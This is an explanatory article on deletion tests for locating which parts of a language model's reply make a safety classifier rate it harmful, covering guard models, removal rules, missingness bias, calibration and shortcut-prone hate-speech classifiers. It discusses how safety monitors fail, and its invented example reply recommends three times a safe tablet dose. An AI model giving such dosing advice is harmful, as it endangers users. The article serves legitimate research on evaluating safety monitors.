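# Can deletion tests reliably show which parts of a model output make it harmful?

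## What a deletion test is and the questions it is asked to answer

A deletion test estimates which parts of a text account for the score a classifier gives it. The tester removes one part, runs the classifier again on the rest, and treats the change in score as that part's contribution. In AI safety, the text is usually a language model's reply to a user, and the classifier rates how harmful the reply is.

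Lenin, Sangameswaran and S note in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) that most language models in production now run with one classifier of this kind on the user's requests and another on the model's replies. Most of these classifiers return a single verdict for the whole reply. That is enough to block it, but an auditor may want to know what triggered the classifier, and a developer may want to cut the dangerous sentence and keep the rest. Both need a localization, a claim that particular parts of the output make it harmful. Deletion is the obvious way to get one, since it works on any classifier that returns a number and needs no access to the classifier's internals.

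### The procedure

The test starts from a prompt *x* and an output *y*. The tester cuts the output into segments, which can be tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model handles as single units), phrases, sentences or whole turns of a conversation. A removal rule settles what happens to the gap: close it up, put a mask symbol there, or fill it with neutral text. A scorer *s* takes the prompt and a text and returns a number, higher for more harmful. The tester scores the full output, removes segment *i*, scores the remainder against the same prompt, and subtracts:

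drop(*i*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, *y* without segment *i*)

This is the leave-one-out drop. A large positive value means the score depended heavily on the segment. A value near zero means removing the segment hardly changed the score. The drop can also be negative, for instance when the segment was a safety warning and the reply looks more harmful without it. Testing an output of *n* segments takes *n* + 1 runs of the scorer, which is little compute.

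*Explaining by Removing* (Covert and Lundberg, 2020) classifies deletion tests by three choices: how to remove a part, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarize the effects as one number per part. Leave-one-out uses the simplest summary method. Two testers who differ on any of these choices can get different answers from the same reply.

Here is an invented example. A medicine has a safe limit of 4 tablets a day. A user asks about it, and the model's reply has four sentences:

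1. It is a common painkiller.
2. You can take twelve a day.
3. A dozen daily is fine for any adult.
4. Store it dry.

| Text given to the scorer | Score | Leave-one-out drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full reply | 0.96 | – |
| Without sentence 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Without sentence 2 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Without sentence 3 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Without sentence 4 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The reply recommends three times the safe dose in two places, yet the test shows only small drops. Anyone who took those drops at face value would conclude that no sentence matters much.

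### What does the scoring

The 0.96 usually comes from a guard model, a model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which judges what the user asked for, from response moderation, which judges the model's reply in light of that request. A deletion test on outputs relies on response moderation, so the prompt stays in the formula. The reply "yes, twelve is fine" means something different after a question about tablets than after a question about eggs. *Llama Guard* (2023) was an early guard model, a single language model that sorted both prompts and responses against a written list of hazards.

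Many guards calculate their score from the probabilities they assign to their own next word. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes the calculation for a guard whose template calls for "Yes" (risky) or "No" as the first word of its answer. The calculation adds up the probabilities of every variant of "Yes" among the most likely tokens, does the same for "No", and compares the sums. A score of 0.96 would mean that "Yes" has nearly all of that combined probability.

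Other guards work while the reply is still being generated. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that classifies a finished response and another that labels each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as it arrives. Lenin and colleagues built a guard that estimates, at each token, the probability that the reply so far is unsafe. It flags the reply once that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. To run a deletion test on such a guard, the tester must also choose how to reduce hundreds of probabilities to one score. Using the highest probability can give a quite different drop in the score after a deletion than using the last.

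A reward model can also serve as the scorer. Developers train reward models on people's preferences between replies, then use them to train language models. Reward scores rise with quality, so the tester has to flip the sign to get a harm score. The scores also tend to mix helpfulness with safety, so a change after a deletion may only mean that the edited reply is less useful.

The remaining option is a judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to rate the text. In *SafeLLM*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine a judge with an ordinary classifier. Their score is α times the classifier's toxicity probability plus (1 − α) times the probability that a language model picks "Harmful" over "Harmless" when forced to choose. They use this score to detect bad replies and find the responsible tokens by other means. If a deletion test used such a score, a drop could come from either the classifier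 or the judge.

The measured importance of a sentence also depends on the scale. Removing sentence 3 of the medicine reply lowers the probability by 0.02, which looks trivial, but on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the same change is a fall from 3.18 to 2.75. Neither scale is the correct one, so a tester with a cut-off for "important" can reach different conclusions depending on which scale they use.

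### How large a segment to remove

Every choice of segment involves a tradeoff between locating the harm precisely and leaving text that makes sense. Deleting only the word "twelve" from the medicine reply leaves sentence 2 ungrammatical and harmless. Deleting the whole reply will presumably make the score collapse, but this identifies the harmful part only as the reply itself, which the tester already knew.

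This problem came up early in research on image classifiers. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on explaining them, compares maps made by covering parts of a picture with a square mask and recording how the score for "tiger cat" changes at each position. It tests six mask sizes, from 10 to 90 pixels a side, and recommends 35 pixels as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. That recommendation is based on how the maps look, so it does not establish the size of whatever the classifier responds to.

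For text, the sentence is a common compromise. *ContextCite* (2024), which traces a model's statements back to the material it was given, works mainly with sentences but notes that the right unit depends on the application. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for sentences in live moderation because waiting for a full response provides plenty of context but takes too long, while single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict and checking each one causes frequent false alarms. Their results don't support the claim about false alarms. On all five of their benchmarks, the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged fewer safe replies than the version built for whole responses (10.8% against 14.0% on one of them), though it also caught harm later. The point about meaning still applies to deletion tests, since it is much harder to say what a reply loses when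 half a word is deleted than when a whole sentence is.

In long conversations, the natural segment may be a turn. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, study dialogues in which a user works towards a harmful request over several turns that each look innocent. To label the evidence, they replaced either a whole user turn or a shorter span within it with neutral text, ran the conversation again, and measured how far a judge's unsafe score fell. They counted a fall of at least 0.40 as strong evidence and one between 0.25 and 0.40 as weak. They tested turns and spans separately, so a turn could receive a label regardless of the results for its spans. They did not test assistant turns, so the labels cannot show whether the assistant's earlier replies contributed to the harm.

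### Necessity and sufficiency

Testing by removal is older than chatbots. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) reports an experiment in which researchers slid a grey square across a picture and watched the classifier's output. The probability of the correct class fell sharply when the square covered the object, which was evidence that the network had located the object and was not relying on the background.

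*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) extended the method to text. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single words from film reviews and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Some words had negative importance, meaning the classifier did better without them. One was "shame", in a favourable review that praised a film for evoking it. They also trained a program to look beyond single words and find the smallest set whose removal would change the classifier's decision.

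The standard measures for sets come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each answer. Take a set *R* of segments that someone claims are responsible for the score. Two subtractions test the claim:

necessity(*R*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, *y* without *R*)

sufficiency(*R*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) − *s*(*x*, *R* alone)

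DeYoung and colleagues call necessity "comprehensiveness". It should be high, because deleting the responsible text should lower the score. When *R* is a single segment, comprehensiveness equals the leave-one-out drop. Sufficiency should be low, because if *R* is responsible for the verdict, it should score about as high alone as the full text does. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the subtraction for sufficiency so that higher is better, since a measure where lower is better is easy to misread. Published sufficiency figures therefore differ in which sign convention they use.

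Hsia and colleagues illustrate necessity with a two-sentence film review. Deleting the supposedly decisive words lowers a classifier's confidence that the review is positive from 0.7 to 0.4, so those words have a necessity of 0.3. Many methods give every token an importance score but don't specify which tokens belong in the set *R*. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the resulting changes in confidence.

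### Three questions behind one number

People use the drop in score to answer three different questions:

- What does the scorer's verdict depend on?
- Which text breaks a policy, or would do harm if someone acted on it?
- Which earlier text led the model to write the harmful part?

One question is about a classifier, one is about the world, and one is about the model that wrote the reply. Their answers will often coincide when a reply contains one blatantly harmful sentence and nothing else of note, which is probably why the questions are so easy to confuse.

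A deletion test gives direct evidence of what the verdict depends on. Every term in the formula is a scorer's output, so the result shows how the scorer responds to this particular edit. Whether that response reveals much about how the scorer handled the intact text is a separate question. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) use deletion this way in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Their guard lists the phrases in a user's prompt that led it to an "unsafe" verdict, and they check this explanation by testing whether the verdict depends on those phrases. They delete text from prompts rather than model outputs, but the logic is the same.

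People are tempted to read too much into the result because a good localization looks right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it, and warns against conflating them. The ERASER results show that highlights people find more plausible can matter less to the classifier. On film reviews, attention weights (the weights a network places on its own inputs) matched the words people had marked better than LIME did, with agreement scores of 0.417 and 0.280. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's answers on altered copies of a text. Yet removing the words LIME picked lowered the same classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

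To find the text that would do harm, we must also assume that the scorer rates both the full reply and the edited one correctly, and that it does so because of the harmful content. In the medicine example, sentences 2 and 3 are dangerous because the safe limit is 4 tablets, and they would be dangerous even if no scorer existed.

The assumption can fail badly. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their guard on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other never did. The guard flagged the harmful reply and passed the safe one in only 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8%, and it typically flagged the harmful replies 40 tokens before the harm began. It was judging the prompt, so cutting the harmful passage out of a reply would probably have barely changed its score, and a tester might then have wrongly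 concluded that the passage wasn't what made the reply harmful. Further training on matched pairs improved the guard, but its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks had revealed little about why it was failing.

A scorer that gives good verdicts may still be a poor guide to where the harm is. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on judging texts and quoting the evidence for their judgements. The best model reached an F1 score (which balances misses against false alarms) of 86.11% on whether final responses were safe, but its quotations overlapped with the reference evidence by only 13.71% on the same kind of scale. The test involved quoting rather than deletion, and the reference evidence came mostly from other language models, which could reasonably have picked a different sentence from the same harmful paragraph. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that a model that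 gives the correct verdict has also found the correct location.

A harm scorer has no information about what caused the model to write the harmful part. Research on citing sources separates causes from support. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls a source corroborative if its content supports a statement, whichever model produced the statement, and contributive if it helped produce the statement. *ContextCite* describes a model that misreads a fact in its source material and writes something false. A search for material that supports the false statement may find nothing, while a search for its causes would lead to the misread fact.

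Leave-one-out can serve this purpose with a different scorer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the version in which the tester removes a piece of the context and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls under the language model itself. The subtraction is the same, but the result now shows what made the response likely for that model and contains no information about harm.

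In the medicine reply, the model may have written sentence 3, "a dozen daily is fine for any adult", because it had just written sentence 2, "you can take twelve a day". Or it may have written sentence 3 because the user's message mentioned twelve tablets. The plain test cannot show which happened, because it deletes sentence 2 and leaves sentence 3 in place, as if the model would have written it anyway. To find out whether it would have, the model has to write the rest of the reply again without sentence 2.

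## How a segment is removed and what the gap does to the score

To score the reply without sentence 2, the tester has to either close the gap or put something else in its place. This choice can affect the score as much as the missing words do.

### Six ways to take out one word

Suppose a user asks how many tablets are safe, the whole reply is "You can take twelve a day", and the tester wants to remove "twelve".

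| Removal rule | What the scorer reads |
|---|---|
| Cut the word and close the gap | You can take a day |
| Mask symbol | You can take □ a day |
| Blocked attention | You can take twelve a day, with "twelve" hidden from the other tokens |
| Neutral replacement | You can take several a day |
| Infill | You can take two a day |
| Average over infills | The sentence with "two", "four", "ten" and so on in turn |

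Cutting the segment is the simplest rule and works with any scorer. Here it happens to leave a grammatical sentence about taking a day off, so the new score reflects a different claim as well as the missing number. The cut also shortens the text by one token and moves every later token up one position. Cutting a whole sentence usually causes fewer problems than cutting a word, but if the next sentence were "That is fine for any adult", "that" would have nothing to refer to.

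Replacing a segment with a mask symbol, or a token that stands for an unknown word, keeps the text's length and the positions of the remaining words. But the scorer also processes the symbol, so the symbol itself can affect the score. Some models learned during training to treat it as a blank, while others process it as an odd string in the middle of, for example, medical advice.

A tester with access to the model's internals can block attention to a segment without changing the text. Attention is the step by which tokens draw information from one another in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The tester can switch it off for "twelve", so that no other token draws information from that word. The other tokens keep their positions and no foreign symbol appears, but the model now processes a sentence with a gap that doesn't occur in ordinary text. A cruder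 variant keeps the token's position and replaces the numbers that represent it with zeros.

A neutral replacement keeps the grammar intact, and the drop in score then measures the difference between "twelve" and "several". Few replacements are neutral, however. Replacing "twelve" with "four" would turn the reply into correct advice, and the drop would include the effect of that advice.

Infilling hands the choice to a language model, which reads the rest of the text and writes something plausible for the gap. The result is usually fluent, though it may be longer or shorter than the original. The change in score now mixes the loss of "twelve" with whatever the new words convey. Averaging over many infills makes the result depend less on any one of them:

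drop(*i*) = *s*(*x*, *y*) − Σ *p*(*v*) · *s*(*x*, *y* with *v* in place of segment *i*)

The sum runs over the possible fillings *v*, and *p*(*v*) is the probability that the infilling model gives to each, having read the rest.

### When the scorer reads text it was never trained on

Most of these rules produce text unlike the text the scorer was trained on, a problem known as distribution shift. If the score falls from 0.96 to 0.60 after a cut, the cause may be the loss of the dangerous number or the broken sentence left behind. A crude control is to remove a harmless segment of similar length by the same rule. In the four-sentence medicine reply, cutting sentence 1 or sentence 4 left the score at 0.96, so closing the gap isn't enough by itself to change that score.

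The usual objection is that the two causes are hard to tell apart. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think it needs a stronger argument. They point out that for one particular trained model, the cause is never in doubt, because the tester changed the words and the score changed. A model trained on text like the edited version would be a different model. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on text unlike anything in that data, the output depends much more on accidents such as the random numbers from which training started.

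One example is a classifier that learned to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask symbol, so each word's importance equals its score minus the symbol's score. The symbol never appeared in training, so the training data didn't determine its score. Retraining the classifier from a different random start could change that score, and with it the importance of every word in the dictionary.

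Hase and colleagues also found evidence that the effect is large. They searched short passages for the words whose removal most lowered a classifier's confidence in its answer to a yes-or-no question. With the same random search, confidence fell by 55.8 points in ordinary classifiers and by 31.6 points in classifiers that had also been trained on texts with gaps. Much of the larger drop therefore probably came from the unfamiliar gaps, although the classifiers trained on gaps may also have learned to rely on less evidence.

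Strange text can also keep a score high when it should fall. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) took questions that a model had answered correctly and repeatedly deleted the word that mattered least to the model, as long as its answer stayed the same. One passage described how Nikola Tesla spent an investor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the right answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Questions in the dataset this example came from shrank to 2.3 words on average. People given the shortened questions scored 31.7 out of 100, compared with 80.6 on the full ones.

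Another question was where the Broncos, one of two football teams in the passage, practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it the question had no single answer, because the teams had practised in different places, but the model's confidence hardly changed. A leave-one-out test would therefore have rated the word unimportant. Feng and colleagues regard that rating as correct and the model as faulty, and they are right if the aim is to learn what the verdict depends on. But the test can mislead anyone trying to find the harm, as it can with a guard that judges only the prompt, because deleting the dangerous words can leave the score almost unchanged.

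Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, because nothing in training had taught the models to give nonsense low confidence. Their results also complicate the argument about random starting points. When they gave one network's shortened inputs to a network of a different design, the second network made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. The predictions would hardly match that often if the networks' responses to nonsense were pure accident, so some of the behaviour must come from patterns in the shared training data.

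Those networks are old and small by current standards, but newer models have a related problem. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) found that models systematically give unreliable probabilities on the kinds of edits that explanation methods use. Every leave-one-out drop depends on the score of a text edited in this way.

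### Missingness bias

Gaps often push scores in one direction, so a tester can't rely on averaging to cancel the errors. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this skew in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, a study of image classifiers. When they blacked out random squares covering half of each photograph, a standard network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently treating the black squares as part of the picture.

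Jain and colleagues blacked out the image regions that LIME had marked as important, and the network changed its prediction about as often as when they blacked out random regions. LIME's explanations were therefore almost useless for that network. They got much better results from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can skip the deleted ones. They considered text the easy case because a word can simply be removed from a sentence.

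To measure the skew, the tester deletes parts of many texts at random and compares the classifier's verdicts before and after. Let *P*(*c*) be the share of intact texts that the classifier puts in class *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the share of edited texts. Then

missingness bias = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*c*) ln(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*))

with the sum running over the classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same. A guard that flags 50% of intact replies and 20% of edited ones has a bias of 0.2 ln 0.4 + 0.8 ln 1.6, or about 0.19. If it flags 45% of the edited ones, the bias is only 0.005.

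### Correcting the skew at the output

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a cheap correction called MCal. It leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its logits, the raw scores (one per class) that the classifier converts into probabilities. If *f*(*x*) stands for the logits of a text *x*, and *x*′ is a copy of *x* with parts deleted, the corrected logits for the copy are

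*R*(*f*(*x*′)) = *W f*(*x*′) + *b*

For *m* classes, *W* is an *m* × *m* table of numbers and *b* is a list of *m* numbers. Training chooses them to minimize

*L*(*W*, *b*) = average over pairs (*x*, *x*′) of CrossEntropy(*W f*(*x*′) + *b*, Class(*f*(*x*)))

where Class(*f*(*x*)) is the classifier's own verdict on the intact text. Cross-entropy is low when the corrected logits give that verdict a high probability, so the correction learns to recover the original verdict from the edited text. The loss is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a solution that only looks best from nearby. For a classifier with four classes there are just 20 numbers to learn, and the training runs that Sridhar and colleagues timed took five seconds or less.

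The skew depends strongly on how much of the text is missing, so they recommend a separate calibrator for each deletion rate. For text, they fitted one at every 10% step, and a tester uses the nearest one. Deleting sentence 2 of the four-sentence medicine reply removes 6 of its 22 words, or 27%, so the tester would use the 30% calibrator.

Their text experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model from Meta, on multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. They replaced random words in the questions with a placeholder and recorded how the model's choice of options shifted. The table gives the missingness bias under each treatment.

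| Treatment | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (placeholder words) | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Dropping the words instead | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Retraining on texts with gaps | 0.170 | 0.152 |
| Blocking attention | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Text is not an easy case, because dropping words barely reduced the skew on one collection and made it worse on the other. MCal removed nearly all of the skew on both. The comparison with retraining somewhat favors MCal, which had a separate calibrator for each deletion rate, while a single retrained model had to handle them all. When Sridhar and colleagues used one calibrator for all rates, it typically did worse than retraining.

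They conclude that missingness bias is often "superficial", an artifact of the model's output rather than a deep flaw that only retraining could fix. Their results support this for the class skew. But the measure compares only totals. A guard that flags half of the intact replies and half of the edited ones has a bias of zero, even if it flags the wrong half after the edit. Correcting the skew therefore doesn't guarantee that any individual importance score is right.

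The main evidence that MCal improves explanations comes from brain scans. After calibration, the regions that LIME and a similar method picked did better on sufficiency. For text, Sridhar and colleagues offer a case study of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on selected exam questions. In one, calibration raised the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a telling symptom for that question. They add that medical experts would still need to check such changes.

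The MCal experiments did not include safety scorers, and the training target looks wrong for them. Deleting a few words from an exam question usually leaves the right answer unchanged, so it makes sense to train towards the original verdict. But deleting the dangerous sentence from a reply can make the reply safe, and MCal would still train towards "unsafe", which would shrink the drop in score that the tester wants to measure. Fitting the calibrator only on deletions of harmless text would avoid this, but someone would first have to mark the harmful parts of the training examples.

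MCal-style corrections are also limited when a guard gives a single probability, as many do, because they can only scale and shift its log-odds. If every deletion uses the same calibrator and the scaling factor is positive, the edited texts keep their order. The segment whose deletion lowers the score most before the correction still lowers it most afterwards, so the correction cannot fix a wrong ranking.

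MCal also needs the logits for both intact and edited texts, and some commercial models don't provide them.

### Which rule suits which scorer

Choosing a removal rule that doesn't disturb the scorer would be simpler. Hase and colleagues compared five rules on BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that they had trained to classify sentences. Under each rule, they removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Since the missing words were the same each time, they attributed any difference in accuracy to the strangeness of the edited text.

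Replacing words with mask symbols and blocking attention to them worked best. On film reviews, cutting words out lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and replacing words with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking them did. Averaging over infills was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best removal method.

The test may be unfair to infills. If "awful" fills the gap in "The film was □", the sentence reads normally but may now have the opposite meaning. Accuracy then falls because the infill added false content, not because the sentence is strange. The good result for mask symbols may also not hold for other models. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict masked words, whereas most current guards and judges were trained to predict the next token.

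Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two versions of Google's next-token model Gemma-2b, one they had fine-tuned to classify texts and an off-the-shelf one trained to follow instructions. They used an attribution method to pick the most important tokens in sentences from film reviews, then removed between 10% and 50% of the tokens. They counted an edited sentence as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to about 99% of the original sentences. For comparison, they also had three language models, which they call editors, fill the gaps.

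These are the shares of edited sentences that ended up out of distribution when a leave-one-out test had picked the tokens:

| Removal rule | Fine-tuned version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting the tokens | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| Unknown-word token | 1.8% | 97.3% |
| Mask symbol | 0.5% | 93.3% |
| Blocked attention | 0.1% | 62.6% |
| Infills by the three editors | 0.9–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

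For the instruction-following version, mask symbols were among the worst choices, and only infilling was less disruptive than plain cutting. This nearly reverses the advice based on BERT. But the figure for cutting ranged from 19.9% to 83.8%, depending on which attribution method picked the tokens.

The low figures for the fine-tuned version are harder to interpret. The test relies on the probability the model itself assigns to text, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language needed to detect odd text. The test may therefore have missed broken sentences in this version. Some evidence suggests that the breakage did little damage, though. All the removal rules largely agreed on which attribution methods worked best for the fine-tuned version, while only the editors agreed with one another for the instruction-following version.

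A guard model is more like the fine-tuned version, while a general-purpose judge is more like the version that wasn't fine-tuned. A tester who switches from a guard to a judge may therefore also need to change how they remove segments.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, saw a similar contrast when they edited prompts for another instruction-following model, Gemma-2 2B. The model had to pick which of two statements made no sense. When they swapped a few words to make the senseless statement sensible, the model's probabilities switched as they should. When they instead added random noise to the numbers representing those words, the model rated both answers about equally likely, as if it could no longer follow the task.

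Yeo and colleagues also blame strange inputs for the failures of SHAP, a method that removes words in many combinations. SHAP rated the swapped words above the rest in both versions of the statement only about half the time. Their preferred method did so nearly 95% of the time, but it works by corrupting those same words and then restoring parts of the model's original computation, so it was always likely to rate them highly.

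### What infills can hide or add

Infills did well in the Gemma comparison, but each editor was instructed to aim for the classifier's second-choice label, and so to change the verdict. Given a harmful reply, such an editor would be steered toward writing a safe version. A large drop would then show that rewriting the segment can lower the score, which is weaker than showing that the segment made the reply harmful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may change the label by exploiting a shortcut in the classifier.

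An infilling model with no target has the opposite weakness: it may put the harm back. Say it gives these probabilities for the gap in "You can take □ a day", and the scorer rates the results as shown (all the numbers are invented):

| Infill | Probability | Harm score | Drop from 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| twelve | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| ten | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| four | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

A tester who draws one infill could get a drop of 0.90 or none. Averaging over infills gives a drop of 0.94 − 0.66 = 0.28, which is steadier but low for the only dangerous word in the reply. In general, if the infilling model restores the deleted word with probability *p*, the average drop is at most (1 − *p*) times the largest drop from any other infill.

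The model guesses a removed word best when the surrounding text reveals it. If the user's question mentioned twelve tablets, or another sentence in the reply says "a dozen daily", then "twelve" is the obvious choice and its measured importance nearly disappears. Barring the original word doesn't help much, because the model can write "a dozen" or "ten". The low score is a reasonable measure of how little a predictable word adds to the rest of the text, but it doesn't show an auditor where the reply states the dangerous dose.

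Infills can also make a segment look too important. A safety-trained language model may fill the gap with "no more than four" instead of a dangerous dose. The score then falls partly because the reply now contains good advice, so the drop depends on the infilling model as well as the scorer.

Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, raise other objections to infilling, based on work with images. Generating infills is slow, and an infill that looks realistic may still be unlike the training data. Their method keeps simple masks and multiplies the classifier's score for each edited picture by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how normal the picture looks. In a leave-one-out test for harm, this would give the clumsiest deletion the largest drop, because marking down a strange text lowers its harm score. Reporting the estimate beside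 the drop, or discarding the strangest edits, would be safer.

Averaging also takes more computation. With 20 infills for each sentence of a four-sentence reply, the tester has to generate 80 infills and run the scorer 81 times instead of 5. A check that takes less computation is to remove each segment in two very different ways, such as cutting it and replacing it with a single infill. If both give a large drop in the score, broken grammar is an unlikely explanation. If only one does, the tester can read the infill to see whether it restored the harm or added a safety warning.

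## What the scorer responds to when it reads the edited output

Even with a fluent edit and no missingness bias, a deletion test locates the harm only if the scorer flags the output because of its harmful content. A guard might flag the medicine reply only because it mentions a painkiller. Its verdict would be correct, but a deletion test would point to sentence 1, which mentions the painkiller but is harmless.

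### Identity words in hate speech classifiers

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest experiment on this problem in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. They trained two BERT classifiers on each of three collections of social media posts, one to flag hate speech and the other to flag abuse of any kind. They then ran all six classifiers on 120 hateful sentences about women or Muslims, taken from HateCheck, a suite of test sentences built from templates. For each sentence that a classifier correctly flagged, they measured how much the classification depended on the word for the group.

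They replaced words with infills of one to seven tokens. The infilling model had trained only on harmless posts, so that it wouldn't put hate back into the gaps. For each word they estimated versions of necessity and sufficiency based on verdicts rather than scores:

- **Necessity:** how often the verdict changes when infills replace the word, alone or with others.
- **Sufficiency:** how often the verdict stays "hateful" when the word remains and infills replace other words.

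In a good hate speech classifier, the name of a group should have fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but low sufficiency, since just mentioning a group isn't hateful.

In one classifier trained to flag hateful tweets, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 0.81 and "women" only 0.29. If those numbers reflected a real fault, the classifier should also flag harmless sentences about Muslims. Balkır and colleagues checked this on neutral and friendly sentences, such as ones declaring love for the group. The classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the sentences about Muslims and 2% of those about women. The table shows all six classifiers, each named after the lead author of its training data.

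| Classifier | Sufficiency of "women" | Harmless sentences about women flagged | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | Harmless sentences about Muslims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

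High sufficiency clearly goes with false alarms, so the test found a real fault, though the match isn't perfect and each group had only about 45 harmless sentences.

A plain leave-one-out test would probably have missed how differently the Founta hate classifier treats women and Muslims. Leave-one-out measures necessity, which was similar for the two words (0.82 for "women" and 0.89 for "Muslims").

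The same results would have misled anyone looking for the hateful content. One test sentence reads "These women disgust me so much", and another replaces "women" with "Muslims". The necessity of "disgust" was 0.96 in the sentence about women but only 0.20 in the sentence about Muslims, where the necessity of "Muslims" was 1.00. These scores correctly describe how the classifier responds, but a tester who used them to locate the harm would conclude that "disgust" hardly matters when the target is Muslims, even though the insult is the same in both sentences.

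The Founta abuse classifier had a different fault, which showed in its low necessity scores. Its scores were the lowest for both groups (0.54 and 0.65), meaning that its prediction often stayed the same when the target changed. It also flagged 37% of sentences that abuse objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower, while no other classifier flagged more than 14%.

Balkır and colleagues compared their two measures with SHAP and LIME, which give each word a single number. SHAP gave "Muslims" similar scores in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78% of harmless sentences about Muslims and the Davidson classifier 22%. LIME gave "Muslims" −0.002, practically no importance, in the Davidson hate classifier, which also wrongly flagged 78% of these sentences. One number per word can't distinguish a word that is necessary for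 the verdict from one that is sufficient for it.

They also repeated the test with mask symbols instead of infills. The necessity of "women" in the Founta hate classifier fell from 0.82 to 0.53, while no sufficiency score moved by more than 0.01. The stable sufficiency scores are surprising because the sufficiency test gives more weight to copies with many replaced words. The results suggest that the fault they found doesn't depend on the removal rule, although the size of a leave-one-out effect does.

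The fault found in BERT classifiers has since turned up in commercial products. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five moderation services with about five million queries and found that the services often rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

### A guard that compares two explanations of the text

One response is to build a scorer that has to account for the whole text. *Safety Reconstructed*, published in September 2026, introduces a guard called LLaDA-Guard for this purpose. Most guards learn to predict one word, the verdict, so during training they can succeed with any shortcut that separates safe examples from unsafe ones. LLaDA-Guard instead measures how probable the reply is if its label is "unsafe" and how probable it is if its label is "safe":

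*s* = ln *p*(reply | prompt, unsafe) − ln *p*(reply | prompt, safe)

A positive *s* means that "unsafe" explains the reply better. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, *s* is the log-odds that the reply is unsafe, so a score of 3.18 corresponds to a probability of 0.96.

The underlying model is a masked diffusion language model, which learns to restore hidden words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. To estimate *s*, the guard hides a random 15% of the reply's tokens and measures the probability the model gives them under each label. It does this three times per label, scales the results up to the length of the reply and averages them. The model was trained on 40,000 examples, both to separate the labels and to restore text under the correct one.

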